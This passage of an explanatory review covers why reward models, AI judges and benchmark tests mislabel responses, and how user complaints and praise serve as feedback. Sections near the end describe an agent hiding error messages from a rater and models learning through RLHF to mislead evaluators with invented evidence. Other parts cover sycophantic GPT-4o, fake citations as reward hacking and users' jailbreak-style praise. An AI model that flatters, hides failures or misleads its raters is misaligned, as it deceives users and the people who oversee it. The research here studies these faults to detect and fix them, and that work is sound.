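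Wrong labels may account for some of the shortfall. Language models wrote the prompts and the responses, and a response written for one prompt may also suit another. Two AI reviewers checked the items, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%, but Zhou and Li don't give an error rate for the labels. A measured accuracy of 70% would mean a true accuracy of 75% if 10% of the labels were wrong, or 83% if 20% were wrong.

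A reward model's scores can depend on the prompt and still rank responses wrongly. Each score has two parts. The prompt-free part is the response's average score across many prompts, and the prompt-related part is whatever a particular prompt adds or subtracts. Suppose the formal definition of armed robbery scores 5 for the legal prompt and 4 for the teenagers' prompt, while the casual explanation scores 2 and 3. The prompt-free parts are 4.5 and 2.5, so the formal response leads by 2. The legal prompt raises that lead to 3, and the teenagers' prompt lowers it to 1. The model still ranks the formal definition first for the teenagers because the prompt-related change is smaller than the prompt-free lead.

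*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) builds a similar split into training. It assumes that a response has two hidden causes, the intention in the prompt and a set of features that don't depend on the prompt, and encourages the reward model to base its score on the first. This targets the right fault, but not every feature that is independent of the prompt is a bias, since correct spelling improves a response whatever the user requested.

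### AI judges make mistakes of their own

Developers often use AI judges to label test pairs, so the judges' errors become part of e. Some of these errors are random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judges' scores varied between runs, in the worst case almost arbitrarily. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports the same instability and also finds that scores bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. If a judge gives nearly every response an 8 or a 9, its scores can't separate a good response from a slightly better one.

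Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how a model ranks the responses. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt with the same meaning and checked whether a model ranked the four responses identically under all three. The best Skywork reward model gave identical rankings for 58% of the items. When two large language models were prompted to rank all the responses at once, Qwen3-235B gave identical rankings for 16% of the items and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 10%. The measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure. A model that ignored the prompt would be 100% consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model's rankings are right.

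Repeating the judgment reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge picks the better response in 70% of runs, independently, the majority of five runs is right 84% of the time. But if a pair triggers a bias, such as one toward long answers, and the judge picks the better response in only 30% of runs, the majority of five is right 16% of the time, and the near-unanimous verdict looks more trustworthy than a single run. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that a judge can also confidently pick a winner where people are divided.

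LLM judges are weak at some tasks that a simple program does well. On RewardBench 2's precise instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 61.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. Newer models probably do better, but a program is still better at checking instructions like these.

### Judging the judge when several ratings are valid

Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its ratings with people's. This can go wrong even if the people make no mistakes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rater thinks more than one rating is reasonable but has to choose one.

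Suppose 100 people are asked whether a response is helpful. Forty would accept only "yes", 20 only "no", and 40 either answer. If those last 40 all choose "no" when forced to pick, the recorded ratings are 40 "yes" and 60 "no", though 80 people would have accepted "yes". Two judges then rate the response many times. The first has the same mix of views as the people but says "yes" whenever it could accept either answer, so it says "yes" 80% of the time. The second never finds both answers acceptable and says "yes" 40% of the time. The second matches the recorded ratings, so a developer would choose it over the first.

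Guerdan and colleagues say the recorded ratings depend on three things: the set of ratings each person would accept after careful thought, how people choose when they accept several, and the slips they make. They proved that even without slips, forced choices reveal which ratings people would accept only if the form has an option for every possible set, such as "both" in the example. The alternative is to let raters tick every rating they consider reasonable.

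In their simulations, slips usually mattered less than forced choices for selecting a judge, even when 30% of human ratings contained a slip. This fits the earlier formula, since label errors unrelated to the judges' own errors reduce every judge's score without changing the order. A rater's habit of answering "no" when torn, however, favours judges with the same habit. Having three people rate each item instead of one helped more than any other change they simulated.

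They also compared five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that agreed most often with people's majority rating performed 34% worse than the best judge at deciding which comments to filter. But the dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. The 34% figure assumes a share of 30%. At 20% or less, choosing the judge by agreement with the majority picked the best one. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a performance loss of up to 31%.

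### When the rater is a set of tests

Automatic tests avoid many of these problems, but they can still be wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real problems in open-source Python software. The prompt is the original report of the problem, together with the existing code. The tests, which the model isn't shown, serve as the rater. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking anything else. A failure is a low rating, and it can mean that the report was unclear, the solution was wrong, or the tests rejected a correct solution.

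OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% for these and other problems. For both shares to fit within that 68.3%, at least 31.1% of tasks must have had both faults, which is about four in five of those with unclear descriptions. One task's description stated only that the software ignored a certain setting, but the tests required an exact warning message that the description never mentioned.

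These shares are probably too high, because one serious complaint from any of the three reviewers was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer independently flagged 10% of sound tasks by mistake, 27% of sound tasks would be removed. OpenAI accepted this to get 500 tasks it could trust, called SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The remaining tasks were somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which means many of the earlier failures were not the model's fault.

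By early 2026 the best models solved 80.9% of the verified tasks, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation that the description didn't call for. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that a correct solution had no reason to use.
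- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The engineers found no serious flaw in the other 56 tasks, so the model's solutions to those were most likely wrong. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If none of them could be solved from its description, even a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, barely above the best models.

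High scores were unreliable too, because a model can pass a task through memory rather than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or task descriptions in detail.

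OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher put the share at 27.4%, and a separate review by engineers put it at 34.1%. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range can be lower than OpenAI's estimate without contradicting it, because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy as broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, OpenAI's engineers found that the main fault was tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.

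Between the two audits, OpenAI also renamed one fault, in which the tests check for things that the description leaves out, from "wide" tests to "underspecified prompts". The change shifted the blame from the rater, here the tests, to the prompt. But the fault is a mismatch between the two, and a developer could fix it by adding the requirement to the description or removing it from the tests.

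## What does a complaint in a real conversation tell us?

Unlike a preference label, a complaint in a conversation can include a reason. Someone disappointed by the long answer about coffee might reply "I have high blood pressure, though", which adds context missing from the prompt. They might instead write "Ordinary coffee does contain caffeine", which points out a false claim, or "Shorter, please", which expresses a taste. But many complaints are vaguer than these, and some are mistaken.

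### Thumbs and follow-up messages

A thumbs-down is the simplest complaint, but it is hard to interpret. It applies to a single response, so it may mean that the response was bad or that the question was too hard for any model to answer well. It may not concern the answer's content at all. In *Putting HUMANS first*, a 2026 study of audio models, slow responses made up 23% of users' complaints and misunderstood requests 13%. A reward model that sees only the text would wrongly attribute complaints about delay to the wording.

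Follow-up messages contain more information. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort complaints into four kinds:

- rephrasing the request
- pointing out a mistake without correcting it
- pointing out a mistake and explaining how to correct it
- asking for information that the response left out

The researchers studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of those messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive.

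Users may complain less often in general, because the LMSYS conversations were chosen from those in which earlier researchers had found feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for complaints and found them in only 9%. But GPT-4o missed about half of the complaints that human annotators found in a sample.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a complaint. Liu and colleagues give the example "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which they take to imply that the first response fell short. Perhaps it did, or perhaps the user thought of the labels only after seeing the plot.

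### Is the response usually to blame?

Liu and colleagues checked three other explanations for complaints: the model had refused the request, the prompt was toxic, or the prompt was poor. They used GPT-4o-mini to find 1,000 complaints and 1,000 cases of praise in each collection, and compared them with random samples.

Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common whether or not users complained, so they can't explain many complaints. Prompts that drew complaints were slightly more toxic than random ones in LMSYS, but not noticeably so in WildChat. Their prompt-quality scores were lower than those of random prompts in LMSYS (0.231 compared with 0.311) and almost equal in WildChat (0.317 and 0.314).

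The researchers conclude that most complaints result from unsatisfying responses. They infer this by ruling out other explanations, so the conclusion is reliable only if they considered all the plausible explanations and tested them well.

The list leaves out mistakes by the user. *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a 2026 study of students' chats with ChatGPT, quotes messages such as "thats wrong its A", but the student may well have been wrong. Researchers often assume that the model was. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, a 2025 study of programming conversations, treats a user's report of an error as a sign that the model failed to follow the instruction.

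When Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against their own labels, only 30% of the messages it classed as complaints were complaints. (In a separate test for feedback of any kind, the figure was 61%.) The groups compared in their tests therefore probably contained many ordinary messages, which would make real differences look smaller.

The quality measure is also a poor test for missing information. It averages seven scores, including creativity, complexity and domain knowledge, and a prompt can do well on all of these while leaving out something essential. Specificity is the most relevant score, though even a specific prompt can omit a fact about the user. Prompts that drew complaints were less specific than random ones in LMSYS (0.222 against 0.312) but about equally specific in WildChat (0.240 against 0.242).

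### Did the complaint add something the prompt left out?

Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for pasta wants a vegan recipe. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this example to explain why the researchers filtered the complaints in their study. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each real complaint should apply to all future users with the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. The rejected complaints may still be useful for personalising responses to the users who made them.

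An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took responses, mostly from older models, that had drawn complaints. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a rewrite after seeing the original response and the complaint, and a fresh response after seeing only the user's request. A reward model then compared the responses, with or without being shown the complaint. The table shows how often the first response in each comparison won.

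| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite against original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Fresh response against original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite against fresh response | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

If a complaint pointed out a fault that was already clear from the request, such as a false claim, correcting it should improve the score whether or not the reward model was given the complaint. If the complaint added a new requirement, meeting it should help mainly when the reward model was given the complaint. The rewritten responses did much better when the complaint was included, so many complaints probably did add a requirement. On WildChat, when the complaint was left out, the rewrites lost to the original responses more often than they beat them, even though a stronger model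 had written the rewrites.

Another possible explanation is that some rewrites contain only the corrected part or begin with an apology, which would make them look odd as answers to the original request. The reward model may also have failed to recognise some real improvements.

The table also shows that most of the improvement came from using a stronger model. Fresh responses generated without using the complaint beat the originals at least 81% of the time, and they did slightly better than the rewrites even when the reward model could see what the user had complained about.

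### What do users complain about?

Shi and colleagues classify complaints by content. Their annotators went through 50 conversations and gave these reasons for marking a message as dissatisfied:

| Category | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Asks for a revision or repeats a similar question | 50% |
| Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 19% |
| Negative feedback | Expresses frustration, annoyance or anger | 10% |
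| Style | Wants a different length, tone or format | 7% |
| Insufficient detail | Wants more specific or useful information | 6% |
| Unrealistic expectation | Expects something the model can't do | 5% |
| Ignored | Implies that the response missed the point | 4% |
| No engagement | Doesn't respond to the model's questions or suggestions | 0.2% |

Half of the complaints fall under "revision", which describes what the user asked for without explaining why. A user might want a revision because the response was bad, they left something out of the prompt, or they changed their mind. "Factual error" is more informative, but the definition doesn't require the user to be right. Only "unrealistic expectation" clearly puts the fault with the user.

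Shi and colleagues have a separate label, "refinement", for messages that repeat or clarify an underspecified instruction. In principle, this lets a developer separate unclear prompts from bad responses. But a message can be both a refinement and a complaint, as when the user adds that the pasta should be vegan. The researchers select their training examples by the complaint.

They turn each complaint into a preference pair in three steps:

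1. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted, based on the complaint.
2. A model writes a new response with this summary as an instruction. This becomes the preferred response, and in the main version of the dataset the response that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one.
3. The pair is stored with the conversation up to the point before the complaint.

The stored prompt therefore doesn't include the wish that makes the new response better. For a factual error this does no harm, because a correct answer was better even before the user complained. For the pasta recipe, it teaches the model to prefer vegan recipes when nobody has asked for them. Shi and colleagues say they want to learn what most users prefer rather than what one individual does, and they chose test examples in which the user's wishes resembled those of other users. But choosing test examples this way doesn't remove unusual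 wishes from the training data.

### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to produce the rewrites from the original request alone. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's fresh responses to randomly chosen requests. Two models and two collections of conversations gave four comparisons.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models trained on rewrites did better than those trained on the fresh responses in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they did worse in all four. In the worst case, Mistral scored 31.8 after training on rewrites and 56.2 after training on the fresh responses. Vicuna scored lower than it had before training.

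One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may then follow the stated ones less closely. This explanation fits the pasta example, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

*WildFeedback* reports better results, but complaints account for little of the gain. Training on its GPT-4o responses raised Phi 3, a small model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares responses and adjusts for their length. Training on GPT-4o responses to prompts from an ordinary preference dataset raised Phi 3 to 32.5%. For another model, Qwen 2, the ordinary dataset did slightly better.

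Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, and that the usual evaluations don't detect this. They asked models to improve responses with and without the user's complaint, using only complaints that should apply to everyone. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of real cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

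The researchers also planted errors in good responses, for example by swapping a cause and its effect, so they knew what needed fixing. The small model fixed 49% of these errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. So even a complaint with no explanation can help a model revise its answer, but an explanation helps considerably more.

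Next, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI judge compare the responses written with and without feedback, but didn't show it the complaint. In real cases where only the response written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked that response 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B, with ties counted as failures. They think judges tend to miss the same problems that models can't fix by themselves, and reward changes of style instead.

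This may explain why the rewrites in Liu and colleagues' experiment did so badly when the complaint was hidden. It is a weaker explanation for why they did not beat the fresh responses when the reward model could see the complaint.

The figures for real complaints are also uncertain, because another AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa. Agreement was 0.81 for the planted errors, so those results are more reliable. On the planted errors, the judge comparing the two responses picked the corrected one 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, since models often detect the improvement, though they miss it more often when the problem is hard for them to fix.

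### What users think but don't type

Someone who stops using the chatbot leaves no follow-up message. In the study of students' chats, expressions of frustration were among the strongest signs that a user was about to stop. Other users carry on without mentioning their disappointment, so researchers have to ask them what they are thinking.

In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people used chatbots for tasks of their own choosing and wrote private notes about the responses. The models couldn't see the notes. About 72% of the reactions were plainly positive. The complaints were that the content wasn't relevant enough (12% of reactions), that it was presented badly (6%), or that the response covered too much or too little (6%). The rest of the reactions expressed partial satisfaction.

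In one example, a user asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. In their note, they wrote that the answer felt generic and ignored that they were going to a conference. In their next message, they asked only for a structured breakdown. Someone reading only the conversation would think the user wanted a different format, when the problem was missing context.

Users often didn't express their dissatisfaction in their messages. Their notes contained 1,000 instances of it, but their messages in the same conversations contained only 450. Three leading models tried to infer users' reactions from the conversation, including the next message where there was one. The models' guesses scored an average of 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the users' notes.

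Presentation accounts for about a quarter of the dissatisfied reactions in these notes, whereas style accounts for 7% of the complaints in *WildFeedback*. Users may notice style problems without bothering to mention them. But the two studies used different categories, and *WildFeedback*'s conversations involved older models that probably made more factual errors. Asking people to write down their reactions may also have made them more critical than usual.

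*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction. It used 107 English conversations from a dataset introduced in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The users themselves had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them, and about 18% of the messages followed a marked response.

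A small language model trained on the messages reached an average precision of 33, where random guessing scores about 18 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The same model scored 32 when given only ChatGPT's response, so the user's reply was barely more informative than the response. GPT-5.1, which had no special training for the task, scored 26 when given the reply alone and 20 when also given the response.

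Some of the examples show how hard it is to tell from a conversation whether a user was satisfied. One user had marked the response as dissatisfying, even though they asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", as if they were enjoying the answers. In a smaller Japanese sample, a user told the chatbot that it had the wrong television programme, yet hadn't marked the response as dissatisfying. Users can correct a chatbot and still be happy with the conversation.

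### When users reward the wrong thing

Praise can be as misleading as complaints. In LMSYS, the prompts that drew praise had the lowest quality scores. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found many attempts to get around a model's safety training, in which users praised the model to encourage it to comply with harmful requests. These users meant their praise, but training a model to produce more of the praised responses would reward unsafe behaviour.

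Users can also penalise a model for admitting that it can't answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, a 2026 experiment on AI refusals, participants were most satisfied with genuine answers but preferred made-up answers to refusals. If the model doesn't have the answer, low ratings for refusals would push it towards inventing one.

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows how users' ratings can mislead a developer at two stages. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs ratings and also used them to judge a small user trial before release, along with users' choices between responses and how they used the model. If people tend to reward agreement, such a trial will favour the same behaviour the training encouraged, so it isn't an independent check. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to put the trial's good results ahead of its expert testers' doubts.

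OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when people change their minds. Someone who presses thumbs-up because the chatbot endorsed an impulsive decision may regret the decision a month later, and asking them again would reveal that the original rating was a rater error. But if they still enjoy being agreed with, their later ratings will favour flattery too.

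## What does a reward model learn when the causes are lumped together?

Developers who can't tell why raters disagree usually pool all the labels and fit one Bradley-Terry model to them. Random mistakes in the labels make the reward model less confident than it should be, but it still ranks the responses correctly. If users have different needs, or many raters make the same mistake, the reward model can rank the wrong response first, and more labels of the same kind won't fix it.

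### Random mistakes shrink the margin

In the earlier example, randomly reversing one label in five lowered response A's share against response B from 80% to 68% and the learned margin from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still won. If the flip rate is the same for every pair and below 50%, every share moves towards 50% by the same proportion, so no response overtakes another.

The cost is extra labels, roughly three times as many at a flip rate of 20%.

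### Different needs can reverse the order

Suppose that 60% of users prefer A by a margin of 2, and the other 40% prefer B by a margin of 4, perhaps because they read the prompt differently. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group 2% of the time. A's share of the pooled labels is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018, or about 54%, so the reward model learns a margin of 0.14 in A's favour. But the average margin across users is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B.

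As in the earlier example of a minority with a very large margin, the labels don't show how strongly the second group feels. Whether A is the wrong answer depends on the developer's aim, since a developer who thinks the majority should decide would accept it. The average also gives a margin of 4 twice as much weight as a margin of 2, although a margin strictly measures how consistently people choose, and people can choose consistently even when they hardly care.

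*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about it and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average. But answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

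### Reward models count votes by Borda's rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income or the instructions they followed. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model combines these contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average chance of being preferred to the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

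The best-fitting scores predict the same number of wins for each response as it actually got. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so responses with more wins must have higher scores.

This is a majority vote when there are two responses, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose 60% of users rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes accordingly. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it comes first with an average of 70% to A's 60%. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, which predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this among the known failures that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

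B may be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of users rank A last. It is more worrying that A would have come first without C in the data. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which others the developer happened to include.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds random variation to each response's value, independently and with the same distribution, the learned ranking of responses normally matches their ranking by average value. Brief lapses of attention might fit this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because one response matters enormously to one group. They also proved, as did Shirali and colleagues, that pooled comparisons aren't always enough to determine the ranking by average value.

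Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much value users can lose in the worst case. They put each user's value for a response between 0 and 1, and let β be the margin for the strongest possible preference. If each user makes only one comparison, then for any training method there is some population for which

best achievable average value / average value achieved ≥ (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

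At β = 5, a user with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite 99% of the time, and the ratio is about 2.5, so users in that population get at most 40% of the value they could have had. RLHF can do much worse, because developers usually limit how far training moves the policy model from its starting point, and under such a limit its worst-case ratio grows at least exponentially with β. The ratio stays near β/2 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat in a majority of comparisons. These figures come from populations chosen to make a method fail, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

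### When most raters miss the same error

Suppose response A is correct and response B is fluent but wrong. Of the raters, 30% notice the error and choose A 95% of the time. The other 70% miss it and choose A only 20% of the time, because B reads better. Overall, raters choose A 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 42.5% of the time. The reward model learns a log-odds margin of 0.30 in B's favour, although the raters who noticed the error prefer A by 2.94.

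Adding raters makes this worse. The majority of five raters picks B about 64% of the time, the majority of 101 picks it about 94% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost always does. To the developer, this looks like a close comparison settled by enough data. The ranking would be correct if more than 40% of raters noticed the error, so a modest improvement in checking would help more than adding a thousand raters.

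Correcting for random flips doesn't help either. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the correction would lower the estimate of A's share from 42.5% to 37.5%, which is further from the truth.

### Training can turn a small bias into a large one

Even a small lead of 0.30 for the wrong response matters, because the policy model then trains to score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step. In the ideal form of standard RLHF, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(k × score), where k represents how hard the developer trains, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

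Suppose the policy model initially writes the fluent, wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one 90% of the time. Training with k = 1 raises the wrong answer's share to 13%, and training with k = 10 raises it to 70%. Some developers skip this training and instead have the model write several answers, then keep the one with the highest score. If it writes 16, at least one is wrong 81% of the time, and a wrong answer is then kept because it scores higher than the correct ones.

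The size of the effect depends heavily on the starting model. If the policy model initially wrote the wrong answer only once in a thousand times, the same training with k = 10 would raise that rate to about 2%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

They study agreement with users' false beliefs, the fault OpenAI found in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Under light training, agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than responses that correct the user. Under heavy training, the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

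### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also miss an error because nobody showed it to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the rater has to guess whether the agent either never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

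Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 because the user can't fix it, and a skipped installation 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure values that run at −3. They therefore prefer it to the visible failure, and training rewards the agent for hiding errors. The rater would prefer the visible failure only if they were more than 83% sure that the agent had hidden one.

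In this setting, RLHF selects whichever policy looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues proved that if this policy isn't actually the best one, it has at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the rater overestimates the results more than the rater would under the best policy. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater and doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive. The second is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent might print a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation worked.

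Giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater can see helps, though not always. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the rater's choices can't show that they value the two cases differently.

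### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and people had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, it wrote a program, which people had ten minutes to test. Training made people more likely to approve the output but hardly made it more correct.

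| Task and reward signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read but more often passed the raters' own tests.

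Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of normal training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to a few hundred before giving them to the policy model. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models, which weren't given the passages at all, couldn't recognise it, so persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward.

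When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so missing text can't fully explain the original result.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters with limited time can't check a long article either.

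The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but the critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result may hold up better, since the code shortened only about a third of those prompts, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Both sides agree that a reward model that can't check the facts will reward whatever sounds right. They disagree about how often real reward models are in that position.

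Citations may be a common case. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that checking them is the laborious step that preference collection leaves out.

### How wrong can a model of the rater be?

A developer could try to describe how raters go wrong and account for it. No such description will be perfect, so it matters how much harm small mistakes in it do. The main results on this question come from research on inferring goals from people's actions, mostly in simulations, and apply to preference labels only by analogy.

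Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes in every situation, but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. They do this by making the person behave oddly only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

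They then rule out such cases with an extra condition, called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the goals, to curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Under that condition,

expected squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

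Even a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula but reverses 20% of labels at random satisfies the condition only for margins below about 0.69. Beyond that, the bound guarantees nothing, even though random reversals don't change the order of responses. The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and many crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As Hong and colleagues moved their assumed model closer to how people played, the error in the inferred goal fell, with no sudden failures.

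Identifying the type of bias seems to matter more than estimating its strength accurately. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and over-optimism. Treating these people as rational but noisy, as the Bradley-Terry model does, sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour. Assuming the right bias with the wrong strength often worked much better.

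A bias can even be informative if the observer understands it. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals, watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing about their goals, because they behaved much the same whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their goals, so watching them removed about half of the uncertainty. Similarly, with the fluent, wrong answer, suppose the developer knows that raters choose A 20% of the time when they miss an error in B and 95% of the time when they see one. The developer can then infer from a 42.5% share for A that 30% of raters saw an error, so the labels that seemed to favour B are evidence against it.

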